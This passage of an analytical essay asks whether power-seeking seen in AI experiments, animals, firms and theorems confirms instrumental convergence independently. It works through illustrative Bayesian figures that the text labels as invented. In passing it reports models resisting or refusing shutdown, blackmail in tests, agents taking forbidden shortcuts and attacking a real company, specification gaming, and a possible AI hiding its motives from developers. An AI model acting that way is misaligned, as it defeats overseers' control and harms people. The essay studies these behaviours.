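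The models may have been reasoning about what was useful, but only for the task they had been given. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that the behaviour doesn't by itself confirm that agents with many different goals would seek the same means. They also found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users. The behaviour is still the best evidence in these experiments for something beyond imitation, and it came from varying a factor on which the two explanations disagree, not from testing more models.

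### What would count as a separate observation?

Observations are more separate when they share fewer causes other than the tendency we are trying to detect. The most valuable observation would come from a model that was trained on little or no text about misaligned AI but was capable enough to act by itself. Tice and colleagues' filtered model meets the first condition but not the second.

Models from different developers also supply partly separate observations, but we have to check that they are doing the same thing for the same reason. In *SysAdmin*, several models sometimes refused a genuine request to stop. Their reasons varied, but they generally doubted that the request was genuine, so their refusals are not several confirmations of a wish to survive.

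Behaviour that nobody prompted would be stronger evidence than behaviour in a scenario built to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack was partly unprompted, since the agents' task was to find and exploit security flaws but nobody told them to attack a real company. Unprompted incidents can still share an origin. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. If two incidents came from one training run that rewarded cheating, they are much closer to one observation than two.

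The same standards apply to reassuring results. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to its test sharply reduced blackmail but didn't improve the model's score on a broader set of checks. If several developers train their models against well-known tests, scores of zero across those models may be evidence of little more than that the training worked on those tests.

### What if future systems share the same causes?

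One could reply that none of this matters for safety. If future AI systems learn from the same text and go through similar training, they will behave in similar ways, and it makes little difference whether they seek power because it is useful or because they have read that AI systems do. Similarly, a newspaper report can cause a bank to fail by prompting customers to withdraw their money.

This is a good reply if the question is how systems like today's will behave. As with the two friends who relied on one radio forecast, agreement among models with a shared training history can be strong evidence about what that history produces but much weaker evidence that capable agents in general seek power. Someone worried about the next few models may need only the evidence about what that training history produces.

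But the reply holds only if the causes stay the same, and developers are already changing them. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, a small amount of new training text removed most of the misaligned choices. How well such changes work also depends on the cause. If models are mostly imitating what they have read, better training text may fix most of the problem. If they take forbidden shortcuts because the shortcuts work, different text may help for a while, but agents could become more inclined to take shortcuts as they get better at finding them.

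Thorstad's distinction between seeking power and seeking it to a catastrophic degree also matters. He accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless people intervene, but Schlatter and colleagues' maths problems involved no significant harm. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals an agent might have, so an agent that resists shutdown to finish maths problems might not do so if that would cause a catastrophe. The models' shared training doesn't settle this, because none of these experiments tested that situation.

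## Do organisms, firms, theorems and AI agents confirm one hypothesis four times?

Experiments on language models may supply only a few independent observations of power-seeking, because the models learned from much of the same text. Evidence from outside computing might make up for this. Animals competed for food and firms for customers long before language models existed, so neither can have learned to compete from stories about AI. But competition among animals may have influenced the models, because the people who wrote their training text had evolved to compete.

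### Who argues from organisms and firms to AI?

Writers tend to make a theoretical case about AI and then mention organisms or companies in support. They rarely combine all four kinds of evidence in one argument. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, quotes Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote one of the theorems on power-seeking. Krakovna finds the theoretical argument for instrumental convergence very clear and adds that "we can observe some of these effects in human systems and corporations". According to AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she gives a theoretical argument more weight when there are also examples of it, and she thinks instrumental convergence has them. She nevertheless called the evidence for power-seeking quite uncertain.

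*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) draws the parallel with biology. The biologist Geerat Vermeij holds that evolution maximises power, meaning the rate at which a living thing acquires and uses energy. Life has gone from bacteria that live without oxygen to warm-blooded mammals, which use energy much faster. The paper finds the same trend in the move from chatbots that answer at once to agents that reason in steps, though it calls the parallel "suggestive rather than predictive". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) combines theorems with AI agents, citing the results of Turner and his colleagues and then the example of agents that learned to seize blocks and ramps in hide-and-seek.

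Some people who appeal to evolution make a different argument, that AI systems will go through a selection process themselves. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who warned that natural selection will favour AI systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else". Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, developed a similar argument in 2023. If they are right, AI systems will seek power because of their history, and similar agents without that history might not. People who accept this argument therefore have a reason not to treat organisms as evidence about capable agents in general.

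### What organisms and firms show

A thirsty animal travels a long way to find water, while a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces the difference to natural selection, which eliminated the organisms that failed to keep themselves going. The survivors have internal substitutes for selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. An appetite for food or territory can work in the same way. Competition adds to the pressure, because faster predators favour faster prey and vice versa.

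Selection can also favour the loss of abilities, as it has in some parasites whose hosts make those abilities unnecessary. Tapeworms have no mouth or gut and absorb food through their skin. The bacterium that causes leprosy has about 1,600 working genes, compared with about 4,000 in its relative that causes tuberculosis, and nobody has managed to grow it in a laboratory dish. By some estimates, about 40% of known animal species are parasites. Domestication provides more counterexamples. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, often by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding.

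For firms, the best-known account is resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). A carmaker that buys all its steel from one supplier is vulnerable to that supplier. It can reduce the risk by buying the supplier, putting someone on its board, or lobbying for cheaper imports. The theory explains why organisations seek control without assuming that anybody in them enjoys it. It also covers hospitals and charities, whose aims differ from a carmaker's, so it is closer to instrumental convergence than the biological evidence is.

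Firms give up resources too. Apple has spent more than 500 billion dollars buying back its own shares, and General Electric split itself into three companies in 2023 and 2024. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers like their firms to grow because growth puts more resources under their control, while shareholders would often rather have the money. Whether a firm expands or gives up resources may therefore depend on whether its managers or its shareholders get their way. Such cases are compatible with the claim that firms *tend* to seek power, but anyone using firms as evidence for it should count them.

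### The conditions, domain by domain

The hypothesis needs a fixed wording before we can test it. Let H be the claim that capable agents of almost any kind, with almost any goals, tend to go after power. This is Thorstad's goal pursuit, without the catastrophic degree. The table gives a verdict on each condition for evidence that adds up:

| Condition | Organisms | Firms | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
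| The evidence concerns H itself, at full strength | Partly, because natural selection applies one standard to every species | Partly, because aims vary but most firms have to pay their way | Mostly, though many models rarely did it |
| The evidence is more probable if H is true | Barely | Somewhat | Yes, in tests that varied how useful the means were |
| No live rival hypothesis predicts it | Fails, because of competition | Fails, because of competition | Unknown, because of human text and competitive training |
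| The evidence needs no controversial assumption that the other domains share | Holds for most animals | Doubtful, because a firm may not be one agent | Unknown, because models may not have stable goals |
| Nobody chose the cases because they fit | Fails | Fails | Mixed |
| The prediction is precise enough to fail | Fails | Fails | Holds in a few experiments |

### Is it one hypothesis?

Each field means something different by "power". For Vermeij it is energy per unit of time, and for resource dependence theorists it is control over what others need. In the theorem by Turner and his colleagues it is the average reward an agent could collect from its current state. In one of the AI experiments it was computing credits from another team's budget. One thing can have more power than another in one sense and less in a different sense. For example, an elephant uses far more energy than a rat,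 but rats have spread over far more of the world.

Organisms also support a narrower claim than H. Natural selection shaped all their seemingly varied goals according to whether they led to offspring. A thousand species competing for food are therefore repeated evidence that food helps with reproduction. People are better evidence for H, because someone who wants to paint and someone who wants to save souls will both find money useful.

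None of the three domains provides much evidence about the catastrophic version of the hypothesis. Even a very ambitious firm needs customers. Thorstad reports a similar point from Gallow about AI, that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options because it would have fewer others to interact with.

### Would we see the same thing anyway?

Organisms would compete for food even if most capable agents had no interest in power, because those that didn't compete left few descendants. Evidence that is about equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio near 1, however much of it there is.

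A loose definition of power has the same effect. According to Hadshar, Joe Carlsmith loosely defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. On that definition, an agent seeks power whenever it pursues anything generally useful, and it is hard to imagine a capable agent that never does. AI Impacts reports Krakovna's own remark that power-seeking is hard to distinguish from rational action. Someone determined to find power-seeking could find it even in the tapeworm, which has lost its gut but gets all the food it needs from a larger animal.

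Boudry and Friederich describe the same problem in talk about genes. One could say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people into making more copies of them by producing floppy ears. In their view this isn't strictly wrong, but it adds nothing to the plain explanation that people like floppy ears. Calling a firm or an AI agent power-seeking may likewise add nothing to the plain explanation of what it did.

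### Assumptions and choice of cases

All three domains share the assumption that the thing under study is an agent with goals. As Stegenga and Menon argue, a shared assumption is a problem only if it is controversial. Hardly anyone doubts that a hungry fox is looking for food. It is much less clear that a firm has goals of its own, beyond those of its managers and owners. For AI, the assumption is disputed. Krakovna called the goal-directedness of AI systems one of her key uncertainties, and thought in 2023 that it might not come naturally to language models. Agents now work for hours on tasks that people set them, which partly answers her doubt, but they might still have no goals that outlast the task.

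People usually choose the examples, too. Someone illustrating competition thinks of lions before tapeworms, and of growing companies before those that split up. Hadshar interviewed six researchers about the strength of the evidence and says that none of them was a sceptic about existential risk from AI. Some people also supply several kinds of evidence. Krakovna pointed to corporations and co-wrote a theorem. Nate Soares co-wrote both a theorem and the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This doesn't make their arguments worse, but agreement between one person's arguments is not independent confirmation.

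The AI experiments do better on this condition because some researchers used ordinary office work and reported low rates of the behaviour. Others designed scenarios to provoke it.

### A prediction that could fail

Hadshar's review contains a stronger cross-domain argument, about specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a goal without achieving its purpose. Teachers do it when they prepare pupils for the test at the expense of their education. OpenAI found that an AI agent playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* went round in circles hitting targets because that scored more points than finishing the race. There are more than 70 such examples from AI. In each one, we can check whether the score went up while the purpose suffered, so the claim that it was specification gaming could have turned out false.

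For power-seeking, a prediction of this kind would say how the tendency changes with something we can measure. The tendency might grow with capability, since *capable* agents are supposed to seek power. *Utility Engineering* (2025) provides a test. It scored possible outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, then measured how well the scores matched models' preferences. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them non-coercive power, but more capable models did not favour them more strongly. The larger models strongly disfavoured outcomes that gave them coercive power.

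This is some evidence against a tendency that grows with capability, and stronger evidence against one that extends to force. But the models were choosing between descriptions, and such choices are easier to train than behaviour. Hadshar likewise warned that models that say they want power may not seek it.

### Competition as a rival hypothesis

Boudry (2025) writes in *The Selfish Machine* that anyone wondering whether to fear a very intelligent machine should ask whether it evolved by natural selection. This suggests a rival to H. Perhaps agents seek power if they come from a long line of competitors, and otherwise mostly don't.

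The rival hypothesis covers organisms. It may also cover firms, because markets meet the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin proposed. Boudry and Friederich illustrate these conditions with products, which vary and descend from older products, while consumers decide which lines survive. The match with biological evolution is loose, since engineers plan ahead and companies copy their competitors' ideas, but firms that never compete for customers still tend to disappear.

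One way competition could shape AI agents is through the text they learn from. Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge. He finds this reassuring because the values include ethical ones, but people also write a great deal about ambition and rivalry. A language model could therefore learn the habits of people with competitive ancestors, even though it has no such ancestors itself.

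The other route is competition during training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a hide-and-seek game that Bowen Baker and colleagues published in 2020. The hiding agents learned to lock blocks in place as barriers, and the seeking agents learned to use ramps to get over them. The agents had no text to imitate, but each team learned by playing against the other, so we can't tell from this example whether agents without opponents would gather blocks.

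### Three domains in numbers

The following figures are invented to show how much the rival matters. Suppose H has a prior probability of 10%, and power-seeking in each of the three observed domains is 90% probable if H is true and 30% probable if it is false. Each domain then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the domains are independent, the ratios multiply to 27, and the probability of H rises to 75%.

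Now suppose that, if H is false, there is a 25% chance that competition is the real explanation for organisms and firms. Competition makes power-seeking 90% probable in each, and without it the figure is 10%. Either domain alone is still 30% probable if H is false (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1), so it looks as strong as before. But the two together are more probable than 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%:

P(organisms and firms | not-H) = 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.21

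Their joint ratio is 0.81/0.21, or about 3.9, whereas multiplying their separate ratios would have given 9. If AI agents are still independent evidence with a ratio of 3, the total ratio is 11.6 and the probability of H reaches 56%.

If competition also reaches AI agents through human text, all three domains depend on it:

P(all three | not-H) = 0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ = 0.183

The ratio is then 0.729/0.183, or 4.0, and H reaches only 31%:

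| Evidence so far | Probability of H if the domains are independent | If competition explains organisms and firms | If it also reaches AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Organisms | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Organisms and firms | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Organisms, firms and AI agents | 75% | 56% | 31% |

In the last column, adding AI agents raises the figure by one percentage point. Competition, the rival explanation, has a 25% chance, which limits the ratio to 4, so a fourth domain, or any later one, that competition also explained would add almost nothing.

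The 25% is a judgement and may be too low. Everyone agrees that natural selection shaped organisms. Under the rival hypothesis, competition is also the *whole* reason for their interest in power, and agents without such a history mostly lack it. Someone who thought this 90% likely if H is false would get a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 from organisms alone. If competition had also shaped AI agents, all three domains together would raise the probability of H from 10% to 11%.

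### Why the theorems are not a fourth factor

The theorems add no fourth factor, because a proof has a likelihood ratio of 1. They affect the prior instead, by supporting one premise of the argument for H, that power would help an agent reach most goals. A reader who was unsure of this premise before seeing the proofs might reasonably have raised H from 5% to 10% afterwards, in which case the 10% in the example would already include the theorems. From a prior of 5%, the same three observations would raise H to 59% if they were independent, and to 17% if competition explained them all.

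Krakovna gives theory more weight where there are examples. This makes sense if the examples meet the theory's assumptions, because a theorem about shuffled goals then applies to real cases. Animals and firms are poor examples for this purpose because neither got its goals by anything like a shuffle.

Theory can also suggest rival explanations. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that an agent may seek power because it is driven to reduce its uncertainty and can discover more in situations where it has a lot of control. Its example is an AI scientist that wants only to find the truth. No competition is involved, and the agent doesn't need power for any further goal. If an agent built to explore gathers resources, its curiosity may be the reason.

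### The best case for counting all four

A believer in instrumental convergence can reply that competition isn't a rival explanation. Food is useful, so natural selection favours animals that gather it. On this view, selection is one way for usefulness to shape behaviour, and reasoning is a faster one, because an agent that can work out that it needs something can seek it without generations of selection.

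*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the companion website to Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an everyday example. Drivers are going to many different places, but almost all of them sometimes stop for fuel. Nobody evolved to visit petrol stations, so the habit must come from reasoning about what is useful. By the same logic, an AI system could want to survive without a survival instinct. In the experiments that varied usefulness, models took forbidden shortcuts more often once the approved route had stopped working, which points to the same explanation.

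This is a good argument that usefulness can produce power-seeking without competition, and the calculation above leaves it out. But drivers fill their tanks without trying to control the fuel supply. The website's step from needing fuel to taking over the world relies on another premise, that an AI would have open-ended preferences that no amount of resources could satisfy. Lions stop hunting when they are full, and many firms hand their spare cash to shareholders. If a defender replies that a superintelligent AI would be different, then organisms and firms can't be evidence of how it would behave.

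### The best case against

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI systems have no reason to develop a drive for dominance, because they are not products of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich add that selection need not produce selfishness if someone else controls reproduction, as breeders do with dogs. AI developers choose which systems to release, and they have reason to discard those that are deceitful or power-seeking.

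Boudry and Friederich concede that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. A capable system might also work out what its developers are looking for and hide its motives. They reply that a system would have to be selfish before it had a motive to hide.

That reply doesn't cover a system that is only trying to finish a task and realises that its developers would stop it. They expressly set instrumental convergence aside and argue only about selection, so their argument weakens the inference from organisms to AI but not the inference from usefulness.

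Heylighen also disputes the inference from usefulness. He argues that realistic situations have too many interacting variables for any computer to calculate a complete utility function, which would rule out the single-minded optimiser that people fear. He seems right about perfect optimisers, but an agent doesn't need a complete utility function to notice that being switched off would interrupt its work, just as a fox doesn't need one to look for food.

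### Observations that would separate competition from usefulness

The two explanations differ most clearly in what they predict about a capable agent that could gain from gathering resources but has never competed with anyone and has learned nothing from those who have. On the invented figures above, suppose the probability that it gathers them is 90% if H is true and 10% otherwise. The probability of H would then rise from 31% to 80% if the agent gathered resources, and fall to 5% if it didn't. One such observation would change the probability of H more than observing any number of further species.

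Nobody has built such an agent yet. Even the filtered text that Tice and colleagues gave their small models came from people. Other comparisons are easier to arrange:

| What we could observe | If competition is the reason | If usefulness is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a hide-and-seek world with a task but no opponents | They mostly leave spare blocks alone | They gather blocks when the task needs them |
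| Agents for which a resource stops being useful | They keep gathering it out of habit | They stop |
| Public bodies that can't go bankrupt | Their interest in growth fades over time | They keep asking for larger budgets |

The row on public bodies is the weakest test because officials are human, with the same competitive ancestry as everyone else. In 1971 the economist William Niskanen argued that they try to maximise their budgets, even though no market selects among their departments. This seems to favour usefulness as the explanation, but the officials' ancestry could also explain it. Firms can't provide a clean test either, because people run them too.

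For the game, researchers should also remove any reward for exploring, since a curious agent might gather blocks just to see what they do. They would also need to measure how many blocks the agent gathered. If it took exactly as many as it needed, that would support the idea that agents gather blocks because they are useful, but would count against the idea that agents want as much as they can get.

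These comparisons may become harder to make. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), also by Boudry, describes a distinction from a recent paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. In breeder scenarios, people decide which AI systems reproduce, while in ecosystem scenarios, systems spread in open environments that nobody controls, and selection acts on them as it does on wild animals. Systems with an ecosystem history would seek power on either explanation, so we could no longer tell which one was right by observing them.
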